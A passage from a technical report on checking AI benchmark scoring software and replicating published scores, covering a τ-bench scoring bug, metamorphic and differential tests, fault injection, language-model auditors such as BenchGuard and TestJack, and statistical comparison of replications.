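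τ-bench's own software uses the verdict from step 3 and never reads the database again, so the fault did not affect it. Published scores from that software don't have this error. The unsafe side effect was in τ-bench's code and the second call was in Chen's, and neither would have produced a wrong score without the other. Chen describes it as an integration failure and makes no claim that τ-bench inflates its own results.

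The controls have to go through the complete harness, by the same route as real episodes. A tester who ran the do-nothing agent through τ-bench's own software would have seen it correctly fail and found no problem. The check that scores an episode twice also needs a failed episode, because one that solved the task passes both times.

### What the error did to the scores

Chen had recorded 4,320 episodes, covering every combination of 30 shop tasks, four agents, six models playing the customer and two customer languages, with three repetitions of each. The model provider offered no way to rerun exactly the same model versions, but the records contained every action the agents had taken. Chen replayed those actions on a clean database and compared the result with the reference.

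The replay appears to be accurate. All 33,402 tool responses matched the recorded ones character for character. The 137 episodes that had ended at the step limit, and so never went through the faulty route, kept their original verdicts.

Passes on the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883. Overall success, which also requires the right text in the agent's messages, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. No episode changed from a fail to a pass.

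| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 4 | 4 |

The losses vary from 24 to 34 points because this kind of fault turns failures into passes, which helps an agent that fails often more than one that fails rarely. The leader changed, but DeepSeek's recorded lead of 0.3 points and Qwen3.7-Plus's corrected lead of 1.2 are both well within the margin of error. There is stronger evidence that DeepSeek fell, from a tie for first place to 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 15.6.

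### Metamorphic tests

For many scorers, nobody can say exactly what score a given output should get. A metamorphic test works without that knowledge by changing an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the score, then checking that the score responds as expected. For example, a tester may not know whether a summary deserves 0.41 or 0.44, but does know that replacing it with the reference summary must not lower the score.

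Two of the bugs in earlier harnesses break simple relations. For example, reordering a list must not change its median. A function that takes the middle item without sorting returns 2 for [1, 2, 3] but 1 for [3, 1, 2], so a single reordering exposes the bug.

One image-scoring function calculated recall instead of intersection over union. A tester can detect this error by marking extra pixels outside the object, which must lower the score but leaves recall unchanged. This test doesn't require knowing the correct score for any real picture.

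Other useful relations for a question-and-answer test include:

- Adding a blank line to the end of a reply must not change its verdict.
- Shuffling the questions must not change the average.
- Relabelling the options, the answer key and the letter in the saved reply in the same way must not change the verdict.

These relations apply to the scorer and not to the model, whose behavior may legitimately change when its input changes. Chen had the simulated customers write in Chinese instead of English and measured how often one agent stalled, repeating very short replies without doing anything. The rate rose from 6.5% to 13.2% in the shop and fell from 9.7% to 4.3% in the airline. These changes are a reason to report the language, but they aren't evidence of a bug. To test only the software, a tester should change saved outputs and rescore them without calling the model.

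### Differential testing

Metamorphic tests can miss a scorer that responds in the right direction by the wrong amount. In differential testing, the tester runs two independent implementations on the same inputs and investigates every disagreement. A user found the recall bug this way. Both implementations should score the same saved model outputs, because otherwise the model's randomness also causes disagreements.

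If two programs agree on all n outputs, the tester can also estimate how often they might disagree on similar ones. With a true disagreement rate of r, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

r ≈ 3/n

so perfect agreement on the 1,584 replies from eight runs of GPQA-Diamond suggests a rate below about 0.2%. That figure holds only for replies of the same kind. A new model that formats its answers differently could cause far more disagreements.

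Agreement between two scoring programs is weak evidence that they are correct if they share code, as OpenAI's GPQA scorer and the Inspect Evals version do. Separately written programs can also agree because both programmers misread an ambiguous rule in the same way.

When programs disagree, a person has to check which one is right, and sometimes the person can't tell. PatchDiff, an earlier tool, compared the behaviour of agents' fixes with that of the reference fixes in SWE-bench. According to Yao and colleagues, reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing fixes as wrong and could not judge most of them either way.

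### Fault injection

A harness can pass all these tests because it is sound or because the tests are weak. Fault injection helps show which is true. A programmer deliberately breaks the scorer, then reruns the tests to see whether any fail.

Chen injected seven classes of defect:

| What the broken scorer does | Check that nothing else could replace |
|---|---|
| Changes the database and never restores it | Do-nothing control |
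| Restores the database only if no error occurs | Error-handling check |
| Restores the database but not the record of the agent's actions | None, because several checks overlap |
| Lets earlier episodes affect later verdicts | Scoring-order check |
| Passes everything | Do-nothing control |
| Ignores the database | Do-nothing control |
| Rejects accepted alternative spellings | Alternative-spelling control |

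Each class had several variants, 21 in all. Chen ran every variant on τ-bench's shop, its airline, and a small synthetic benchmark written for the purpose, which made 63 combinations. The main result leaves out six of them because Chen couldn't show that the broken scorer behaved differently from the working one. The checks detected 54 of the other 57 and raised no false alarms on the repaired scorer.

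All three misses came from one variant, which went undetected on all three targets. That variant is a scorer that hides its own internal errors. The error-handling check must detect an error before it can test what happens next, so it recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure. Testers should therefore investigate any unexpected "not applicable" result.

Chen wrote both the faults and the checks, so 54 out of 57 doesn't predict how many unknown faults the checks would find in another harness. The three targets are also less varied than they sound, because the shop and the airline share scoring code.

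The results show which checks to start with. The do-nothing control caught 15 of the combinations that no other check caught. The scoring-order check caught nine such combinations, the error-handling check six and the alternative-spelling control five. The other four checks caught only combinations that at least one other check also caught. One of these four, the end-of-session check, responds to the real τ-bench defect without a second scoring call. A redundant check can still save time by showing where the fault is.

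### A benchmark the checks could not test

Chen also tried the checks on AppWorld, an agent benchmark with independently written software, but the attempt failed. The reference-solution control requires the correct final state of the database. AppWorld creates that state only inside its own run loop, and Chen's software couldn't rebuild it from the recorded actions. Only three of the 21 tasks set aside for the test looked usable, and those were false positives caused by the same rebuilding problem. Chen reports no detection rate for AppWorld.

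An outsider therefore can't check AppWorld's scorer by this method, but that doesn't show the scorer is wrong. So far, the method has worked on only one benchmark. Benchmark owners could make the check possible with a fairly small change, by providing a supported way to create a fresh environment, run the reference solution in it and read the final state.

### Reading transcripts

Automatic checks find only the kinds of fault someone thought to test for, but a person who reads what the model did and what the scorer decided can notice others.

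Reading at random works for common faults. If a fault affects a share r of the transcripts, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one example is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Reading 50 randomly chosen transcripts gives a 92% chance of seeing a fault at least once if it affects 5% of transcripts, but only a 39% chance if it affects 1%. Starting with the transcripts behind surprising results is more efficient. These include tasks that every strong model fails, tasks that only a weak model passes, and passes that took hardly any work.

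Surprisingly high scores deserve as much attention as low ones. Otherwise, reading transcripts becomes another form of uneven debugging. An evaluator can avoid this by deciding in advance how to select transcripts and applying the same rule to every model.

Parts of a score can also be surprising when the total isn't. In Chen's recorded results, the database check passed 97% of all episodes, yet the totals ranged from 86% to 98%, which looks like an ordinary spread between good agents. The totals looked normal because the text check still worked and accounted for half of the 247 recorded failures. Anyone who had looked at the two checks separately could have seen that the database check almost never failed an episode.

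Evaluators can also report how much of a score their records support. Chen describes an audit by Gao and Zhou that used the stored evidence to sort each of 300 completed records from a newer version of τ-bench into "pass", "fail" or "unknown". In 24 of the 300, the scorer's verdict disagreed with the recorded actions. If P records clearly pass, U are unknown and N is the total, the true score lies between P/N and (P + U)/N. For example, if a hypothetical set of 300 records had 200 clear passes and 30 unknowns, the true score would be between 67% and 77%.

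Software can do some of the transcript reading. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built scanners that search transcripts for signs of a faulty benchmark, and compared the results with human labels. The scanners found verified problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that a person reading a few transcripts at random would probably miss. But they also missed some known problems, and their accuracy varied a lot with the benchmark, the type of flaw and the scanning model.

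### Using language models to audit tasks

A language model can also audit the tasks themselves. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which gives a model everything that defines a task: the instructions, the reference solution, the scoring script and the description of the computing environment. BenchGuard asks the model to look for contradictions between them and requires it to cite specific lines for each finding.

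Tu and colleagues first ran it on the 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench, which nine subject experts had helped review. The benchmark's developers confirmed 12 faults. In one task, the instructions named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. In another, the instructions specified chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the scoring script checked for drug names. People who write a task have trouble seeing faults like these because they already know what they meant.

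BenchGuard found the 12 faults itself, so they can't show how many it misses. BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, allows a better test because experts had already revised 17 tasks in a set of 50. Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 issues. Five auditing models together identified 20 of the 24 exactly, and the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13. Phylo, a company that employs four of BenchGuard's six authors, had published the expert revisions, so a repeat with outside experts would be stronger evidence.

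The five models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates, and 272 of these matched nothing that the experts had changed. Tu and colleagues sorted the unmatched ones:

- 24 were concrete contradictions that could change a score. They came from five tasks, and the experts had apparently missed them. In one, the scoring script deleted a minus sign.
- 44 asked for clarifications that were reasonable but didn't affect the score.
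- 204 were generic complaints about scoring, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests for information that the harness already supplied.

Just over half of all the findings were therefore noise, but separating it from the real findings took less than an hour. The audit itself cost $14.38 and took under 12 minutes. The repairs to ScienceAgentBench that followed changed the reported scores of some Qwen models by between −1.9 and +2.0 points.

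Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used the same idea on a much larger scale. Their auditing agent, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, can open files and run commands. It examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13% in mathematics and 14% in coding, but about 42% in both medicine and safety, where scoring more often relies on judge models or detailed marking guides.

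The 25.7% figure is probably too high. When the researchers checked 56 major findings by hand, 73% were fully correct and 91% were at least partly correct. If the 73% rate held for all major findings, about 19% of the tasks would have a major fault. This is a rough estimate because the sample came from only 12 prominent benchmarks. The auditor also misses some faults, having found only 14 of the 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 fixed independently.

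The auditor found major faults in more tasks when it could read transcripts of what agents had done as well as the task files. On eight benchmarks, the share of tasks with such findings rose by 8.5 percentage points. With only the task files, the auditor caught on average about half of the major faults that it found with transcripts. On SWE-bench Verified, 23 of 25 findings from audits with transcripts were fully correct.

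Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by just under 10% on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2. That doesn't prove the tasks were unfair, because removing tasks that were just difficult would also raise scores. Wang and colleagues report a test meant to rule this out for the findings from transcripts. Even so, a benchmark owner should repair a flagged task or have a person confirm the fault before removing the task.

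### Using language models to audit passes

Removing unfair tasks can still leave fair ones with weak tests that accept wrong answers. TestJack, a tool built by Yao and colleagues, looks for these cases by auditing fixes that a coding benchmark has already accepted. For each fix, an auditing agent lists the task's requirements, looks for one that the fix may violate, and writes a test for it. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the audited fix fails it. A reviewing agent then rejects tests that check for anything beyond the task's requirements.

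TestJack uses a filtered form of differential testing. It is designed to penalise a fix only for violating the instructions, whereas a plain comparison with the reference solution would also penalise harmless differences.

| Benchmark | Passes audited | Share refuted | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
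| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

In one refuted case, the task was to make a music server remember where each album's artwork was stored, which required a new column in its database. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the code that finds the artwork but never created the column, so the server couldn't save what it found. The fix passed because the benchmark tested only whether the code could find the artwork.

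The high rate of refuted fixes on DeepSWE is surprising because the benchmark uses its own tests, written to avoid the weaknesses of SWE-bench. Longer instructions may explain part of it. If an agent has a 3% chance of violating each untested requirement, it has a 9% chance of at least one violation on a task with three such requirements and a 44% chance on a task with 19. A fix counts as refuted even if it breaks only one minor requirement, so "34.4% refuted" doesn't mean that a third of the fixes are useless.

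The number of false alarms is unknown. Yao and colleagues use tests that anyone can rerun to check whether a fix behaves differently from the reference solution. But the reviewing agent, which is also a language model, decides whether the task required the fix to match it. The result would be much stronger if a person judged a random sample of a few hundred refutations.

TestJack's cheaper variant shows how much the results depend on this judgement. It audits a few fixes per task in depth, then runs the tests from those audits on all the other fixes for the same task. On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, this cost $4,037, about 85% less than the full audit, and found 72% of the full audit's refutations. But it refuted 1,863 fixes, compared with the full audit's 1,265, and only 49% of its refutations matched the full audit's.

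Yao and colleagues mainly blame vague instructions. One task introduced a setting without defining exactly when it should be true. All 30 audited fixes used one reasonable reading, while the reference solution used another, so a test based on the reference failed every fix. If most models skip a requirement that the instructions don't state, TestJack classifies the problem as a flaw in the instructions rather than in the fixes. Yao and colleagues found at least one such requirement in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks.

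The full audit of these three benchmarks must have cost about $26,000, or $9 per pass, compared with about $1.40 for the cheap variant. Someone who needs a corrected score should pay for the full audit on a random sample of passes. The cheap variant is better for finding weak tests and vague instructions, because a person can review each new test once.

Writing better tests in advance doesn't replace looking at real fixes. SWE-ABS, a tool that strengthens a benchmark's tests without using any submissions, found only 10% of the full audit's refutations. TestJack can't find correct fixes that a benchmark wrongly rejected, and it assumes the reference solution is right. A benchmark owner would also need a task audit to cover those faults.

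### When the auditor's maker is also being scored

TestJack's auditor is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the fixes it examined came from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The auditor could favour OpenAI's models without anyone intending it. It might judge code to be sound because its style is familiar. More plausibly, related models might misread a task in the same way, so the auditor wouldn't test what the other model got wrong.

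In an invented example, two models each pass 100 of 200 tasks, and 30 of each model's passes are wrong. The auditor catches 27 of the wrong passes for the rival model but only 21 for the model related to the auditor. The corrected scores are 36.5% and 39.5%, although the two models are equally good. Rerunning the tests would not reveal this bias, because every refutation is right. As with uneven debugging, the bias comes from the errors that nobody found.

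Executable tests do protect against the opposite problem, wrongly refuting a correct fix. If GPT-5.5 refuted such a fix by Claude, Anthropic could run the test, read the instructions and object. BenchGuard's line references allow the same kind of check on task audits.

None of these studies shows that an auditor favours its own family, but BenchGuard shows that models from different companies report different problems. Only GPT-5.4 reported judge models that were too closely tied to one method of solving a task, while the two Claude models reported the most problems with randomness. At least three of the five models identified 11 of the 24 expert issues. Those audits looked only at the tasks, so they can't show whether a model is lenient towards answers from its own family.

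The risk is smaller when the auditor never sees any model's output. Even then, it may flag tasks that it finds confusing. If models related to the auditor fail the same tasks, removing those tasks helps that family most. Anyone who drops flagged tasks should publish every model's score with and without them.

Using auditors from several companies is the obvious remedy, and for task audits it costs almost nothing, since BenchGuard's $14.38 already paid for five models from three companies. For audits of passes, a second auditor can re-examine a sample. Suppose GPT-5.5 and a Claude model both audit the same 200 OpenAI fixes and 200 Anthropic fixes. If neither favours its own family, the gap between their refutation rates should be about the same for both sets. With refutation rates near 35%, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is at most

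√(4 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 200) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 points, so the experiment would reliably detect only a large bias. At $9 a fix, the second auditor's 400 audits would cost about $3,600.

Fault injection can test the auditor more directly. A programmer plants the same known faults in correct fixes written by each company's models, removes the models' names, and counts how many of the faults the auditor finds. If it finds clearly fewer in code from its own model family, the evaluator should use a different auditor for those fixes.

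## Replicating a published score

A published score can still be in doubt after the harness passes all of these tests, because the tests don't show which version, settings and tasks the seller used. To check the score, someone else has to reproduce it, which they can do in three ways. Rescoring means scoring the seller's saved outputs again. Rerunning means running the same code on the same model again. Reimplementing means writing new code from the benchmark's description and running that.

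| Grade | Records it needs | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | Transcripts, answer key, scoring code, list of excluded tasks, judge model if there is one | Scoring bugs, missing verdicts, wrong averages | Staff time |
| Rerunning | Code version, prompts, settings, exclusions, exact versions of the model and any judge | Lucky runs, unreported settings, faults at the model's host | Model calls |
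| Reimplementing | The tasks, a full description of the rules, and the same model, prompts and settings | Bugs in the original code, rules that the description leaves out | A programmer's time and model calls |

Rescoring can't show whether the seller picked a lucky run, because it starts from that run's outputs. Rerunning the original code repeats any bugs in it. A new implementation avoids those bugs, but if it produces a different score, the cause could be almost anything. Rescoring first therefore makes sense if the records exist.

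### Rescoring saved outputs

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) used stored runs to work out why one scaffold, HAL Generalist, had scored so badly on τ-bench's airline tasks. τ-bench compares the database with the reference only when a conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent calls certain tools or the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist often sent a closing message that got no such reply, and the harness then recorded a zero without checking the database. The harness checked the database for 98% of the episodes from another scaffold, Tool-Calling, but only 51% of the Generalist's.

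Replaying the recorded actions and grading the result raised the Generalist's accuracy on 41 tasks from 30% to 43% but barely changed Tool-Calling's. A rerun would have reproduced the fault because the same code would have skipped the same kind of episode.

An outsider can also apply a different scoring rule to old runs. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) does this for eight benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, contest scores separate the top ten agents, but all ten tie if they are scored only on whether they beat the median human. On SWE-bench Verified, neighbouring agents in the top ten differ by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests.

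Rescoring takes little work if the original evaluator kept good records. Chen published 232 megabytes of saved records for the τ-bench audit, with software that recomputes the results offline. The program won't start if it finds an access key for a model, so an offline check can't accidentally become a new run. Chen published the records themselves, reasoning that instructions for regenerating them would reproduce a different system months later.

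The records have to include everything the verdict depends on. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) had two judges, Codex and Claude, each with and without access to the screenshots, diagnose computer-use agents' runs. Removing the screenshots changed 12 of Codex's verdicts and 13 of Claude's. Without them, each judge found about half as many of the successful runs that the benchmark had wrongly failed.

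### When the records can't settle a verdict

If P of N records clearly pass and U remain undecided, the records support a score anywhere from P/N to (P + U)/N. *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* (Gao and Zhou, 2026) calculates this range for five benchmarks, labelling the records with checklists based on each benchmark's own definition of success.

| Benchmark | Reported score | Range the records support | Undecided |
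|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench, shop tasks | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% |
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo (usefulness and security) | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0% |
| MiniWoB (simple web pages) | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0% |

On τ³-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the published percentages correspond to 231 passes in 300 records. The evidence supports 212 of those passes and leaves one more undecided. The reported score of 77.0% is outside the range the evidence allows, so missing evidence can't explain the gap. Most of it must come from records in which the scorer's verdict conflicts with what the agent did. On AndroidWorld, the reported score is inside the range, but many records lack the phone's final state, which makes the range so wide that it supports almost no conclusion.

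Gao and Zhou reproduced AppWorld's published score exactly, using only the records that AppWorld already saves. Chen's scorer checks couldn't run on that benchmark because they needed a correct final state to compare with.

These ranges cover only the gaps in the records of particular runs, so they are not margins of error. Even AppWorld's 73.3% could change by several points in a new run.

### Rerunning the same code

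A rerun is most informative when someone compares it with the original question by question. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, reran three models on 14 benchmarks from Stanford's HELM and compared each result with HELM's official records:

- On a test of matching product listings, the rerun selected different examples from the official run, although both followed the same recipe. A change in the data-processing software had put the rows in a different order.
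- On a reasoning test, the official records for the Pythia model contained empty replies, all scored zero. The rerun produced real replies with low but non-zero scores, so the published result was the faulty one.
- On a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores matched, which is consistent with ordinary randomness in the replies.

Replicating a published score requires the right version of a benchmark as well as the right name and code repository. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) documents changes to τ²-bench between version 0.2.0 (October 2025) and version 1.0.0 (March 2026). The newer version adds a judge model to the scoring of some shop tasks. It also has different reference actions or customer scripts for some tasks that kept the same identifiers. Anyone who matches results from the two versions by identifier will sometimes be comparing different tasks.

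Matching a developer's score is also a good way for outsiders to test their own setup. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, does this when it runs downloadable models on its own servers. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reproduced the Chinese developer's results on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics exam to rule out configuration errors. It also found that CAISI's scores on other mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without Z.ai's custom prompt, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. An outsider who didn't know about that prompt might have accused Z.ai of inflating its scores.

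Agent tests are more expensive to rerun than other tests. According to TinyFish's *What a benchmark score actually contains*, which cites the EvalEval Coalition, the 21,730 agent runs for Princeton's HAL leaderboard cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. At that average, running a 500-task benchmark once costs about $900, but running leading models on long tasks costs far more.

### A seller's 80% against an outsider's 76%

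Suppose a seller reports 80% on 500 tasks, which is 400 passes, and an outsider gets 76%, which is 380. If they had used two separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.76 × 0.24/500) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 points. The 4-point gap is 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 13% of the time. On this calculation the outsider has no case.

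But they used the same 500 tasks, so luck in the choice of tasks can't explain the gap. Only the tasks on which the two runs disagree matter. Let b be the number of tasks that only the seller's run passed, and c the number that only the outsider's run passed. Then b − c must be 20. If the two setups are equivalent, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, which gives McNemar's test:

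z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

| Only the seller's run passed | Only the outsider's run passed | z | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.2% |
| 60 | 40 | 2.0 | 5% |
| 96 | 76 | 1.5 | 13% |

The bottom row has 172 disagreements, which is how many we would expect if the two runs' results on each task were unrelated. It therefore gives the same answer as the first calculation. Real runs usually disagree on far fewer tasks, because most models always pass the easy tasks and always fail the hardest ones. The gap is significant at the 5% level if the runs disagree on 104 tasks or fewer.

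NIST's *New Report*, a notice about statistical methods for evaluations, says that benchmark analyses commonly confuse different notions of performance. The choice between these two calculations involves this distinction. Pairing the tasks tests whether the setups differ on these 500 tasks, which is what matters in a replication.

Sellers often publish only the total, so the outsider can't count b and c. The outsider can instead run the test twice and count the number of tasks, D, whose result changes. If the seller's setup is equivalent, the gap between any two runs has a standard deviation of about √D tasks. If 50 tasks change, the standard deviation is about 7 tasks, or 1.4 points, so a gap of 20 tasks is 2.8 standard deviations.

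A gap too large for chance can still have an innocent cause. The outsider should rule out the causes roughly in this order, starting with those that need no new model calls:

1. Different tasks. CAISI's version of SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 489 tasks instead of 500. Exclusions alone could explain the gap here: a run with 382 passes scores 80% if the seller left out 23 tasks and 76% if all 500 count.
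2. Different kinds of score, such as a single attempt against an average or the best of several attempts.
3. Different scoring. One scorer should mark both sets of outputs.
4. Failed requests, empty replies and cut-off replies in either run.
5. A different model version, prompt, reasoning level, scaffold or token budget. The outsider should change these one at a time. CAISI (2026) says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget.
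6. Selection by the seller. If everything else matches, the remaining question is how many runs the seller made before publishing one.

### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

METR has published one of the few direct comparisons of two harnesses on the same agent tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 it moved these tests from Vivaria, software it had built itself, to Inspect, and it also revised its set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives results for three models in every combination of software and tasks, in minutes:

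| | Vivaria, old tasks | Inspect, old tasks | Vivaria, new tasks | Inspect, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR also tested two newer models on the old tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 289 in Vivaria and 270 in Inspect.

All the new estimates were inside the old confidence intervals, but METR points out that this is a weak test, because those intervals (49 to 171 minutes for o3, for example) also account for chance in which tasks were selected, and the tasks hadn't changed. When METR paired the results by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold and prompts suited them slightly better. The shift for Sonnet 4.5 was bigger but not statistically significant.

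Vivaria and Inspect gave nearly the same time horizons on the new tasks. Changing the tasks made a bigger difference, at least for o3, whose horizon rose by 22 minutes in Vivaria and 41 in Inspect. The agreement between the two programs is reassuring about both, but METR ran both sides of the comparison and knew the tasks well, and an outsider working from a written description might not have matched the results as closely.

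METR re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some were very old and would have needed a different scaffold, and some had been too far from the leading models to affect the trend. METR had tested an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew those models, but only in Vivaria. Outsiders can still check the calculations for all 33 models because METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

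### Writing new code from a description

A stranger who reimplements a test depends on the description, and descriptions leave out rules that seem obvious to whoever wrote them. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The usual formula is

perplexity = exp(L/N)

where L is the model's total loss on the text and N is its length. Batzner and colleagues show that one script counts the length in tokens and EleutherAI's harness counts it in words. For Llama-2-7B, the same loss gives 5.47 by one count and 8.79 by the other. The whole difference comes from the text having about 1.28 tokens per word. Someone who read only "perplexity on WikiText" could write correct code and conclude that the published figure was badly wrong.

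### Scores that depend on a judge model

If a judge model did the scoring, even rescoring needs a model. Chen cites work by Yin and by Mahmood and colleagues showing that scores vary with both the judge and its prompt. Changing where the judge is hosted can also change its verdicts, as it did for gpt-oss-120b.

Changing the judge can't move a score by more than the share of verdicts on which the two judges disagree, which is easy to calculate from saved verdicts. In version 1.0.0 of τ²-bench, only 40 of the 114 shop tasks contain anything for the judge to check, so a new judge could directly affect at most 35% of them.

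A judge may also come from the company whose model it is scoring. An outsider who has the saved replies can have another company's model judge them too. In an invented example, OpenAI's judge gives OpenAI's model 80% and Anthropic's model 76%, while Anthropic's judge gives them 77% and 79%. Each judge scores its own maker's model higher than the other judge does, but these four numbers can't show whether one judge is biased or both are. To find out, people would have to mark the replies on which the judges disagree, without knowing which model wrote them. They should also mark a sample of the other replies, since two judges can make the same mistake. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses human labels this way, as the reference for comparing judge models with τ²-bench's own scorer.

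A company can also withdraw a judge model. People can still audit the old transcripts and verdicts, but nobody can score a new model with the old judge. While the old judge and its replacement are both available, the benchmark's owner can have them mark the same replies and publish the difference for each model. A downloadable judge avoids the problem because anyone can keep a copy.

The exact version of a model matters even while the model is available. By default, version 0.2.0 of τ²-bench simulated the customer with "gpt-4.1", an undated name that OpenAI could point at a different version at any time. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* specified the dated version instead, and evaluators should do the same for judge models.

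### How often an outsider can replicate a score

Few published scores come with enough information to replicate them. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) grouped about 102,000 public results into roughly 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked each for the minimum settings needed for a rerun. For an ordinary test, these were only the temperature and the limit on reply length. At least one required setting was missing in 96.5% of the combinations. For agent tests, they also looked for the evaluation plan and its limits, and found neither in any case.

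For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

These figures may be too pessimistic, because a setting missing from the database might still be in a paper or a code repository. They also don't include how many scores come with code or transcripts, so the share that an outsider could replicate is unknown.

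For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where more than one organisation had measured the same thing, the scores differed by more than 5%. Reuel and colleagues did not account for chance, so some of those differences may be noise, but others probably come from different settings.

The developers' choice of benchmarks adds to the problem. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. For most of them, a reader can't compare a developer's score with one in a rival's announcement. Baack and colleagues left out system cards, which may contain more shared benchmarks, and outsiders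 can still run any public benchmark.

Even a score that replicates may not support the seller's broader claim. CAISI matched DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score for V4 Pro. The model was level with American models about two months older on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but about eight months behind the leading models on CAISI's set, which was fixed in advance and included private tests. CAISI is a US agency assessing a Chinese model, so it isn't neutral, but fixing the set in advance prevented it from picking benchmarks after seeing the results.

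### A shared format for results

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 members hosted by Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the University of Edinburgh, designed a common format called Every Eval Ever. Each record lists who ran the test and whether they developed the model, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. An optional second file contains the individual questions, replies and scores. That file is the most useful part for replication because it allows both rescoring and the paired comparison of 500 tasks.

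Converters produce these records automatically from the logs of HELM, Inspect and EleutherAI's harness. If two sources report different results, the database keeps both. For example, it holds the conflicting MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, with the information needed to tell them apart. *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, by IBM Research, a partner in the project, estimates that reproducing everything in the database would cost up to $370,000, even without agent tests, reasoning models or repeated runs.

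The format can't supply what evaluators never recorded. It allows blank fields because a stricter rule would have excluded most existing results. Batzner and colleagues found that, on average across 31 source formats, only 23% of records included the temperature and 27% the hosting platform. Those averages weight small and large sources equally. When each record is weighted equally instead, the platform is missing or marked as unknown in 98% of records.

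It isn't clear how far CAISI uses the format. The public evidence for adoption is Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), which says that CAISI "has adopted the schema", but Founders Pledge gave the coalition $63,000 and is describing its own grant. Reuel and colleagues, who built their reporting tool as part of the coalition, mention only "ongoing engagement" with CAISI. CAISI published its DeepSeek results in May 2026 as ordinary tables and didn't mention the format, though it may use the format internally or have adopted it since.

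## Who should verify evaluation software, and how

Few sellers publish enough for outsiders to replicate their scores, so the usual proposal is to give outsiders access to the company. In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies promised to do that. But people use "independent evaluation" for three different jobs, and most of the outsiders now getting access to AI companies aren't there to check scoring software.

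### Three jobs with one name

An evaluator tests a model by giving it their own tasks in their own harness. Running the seller's software repeats the seller's test on the evaluator's machines. Verifying the software means checking whether the harness returns correct verdicts, using known-answer controls, planted faults and the other methods described earlier.

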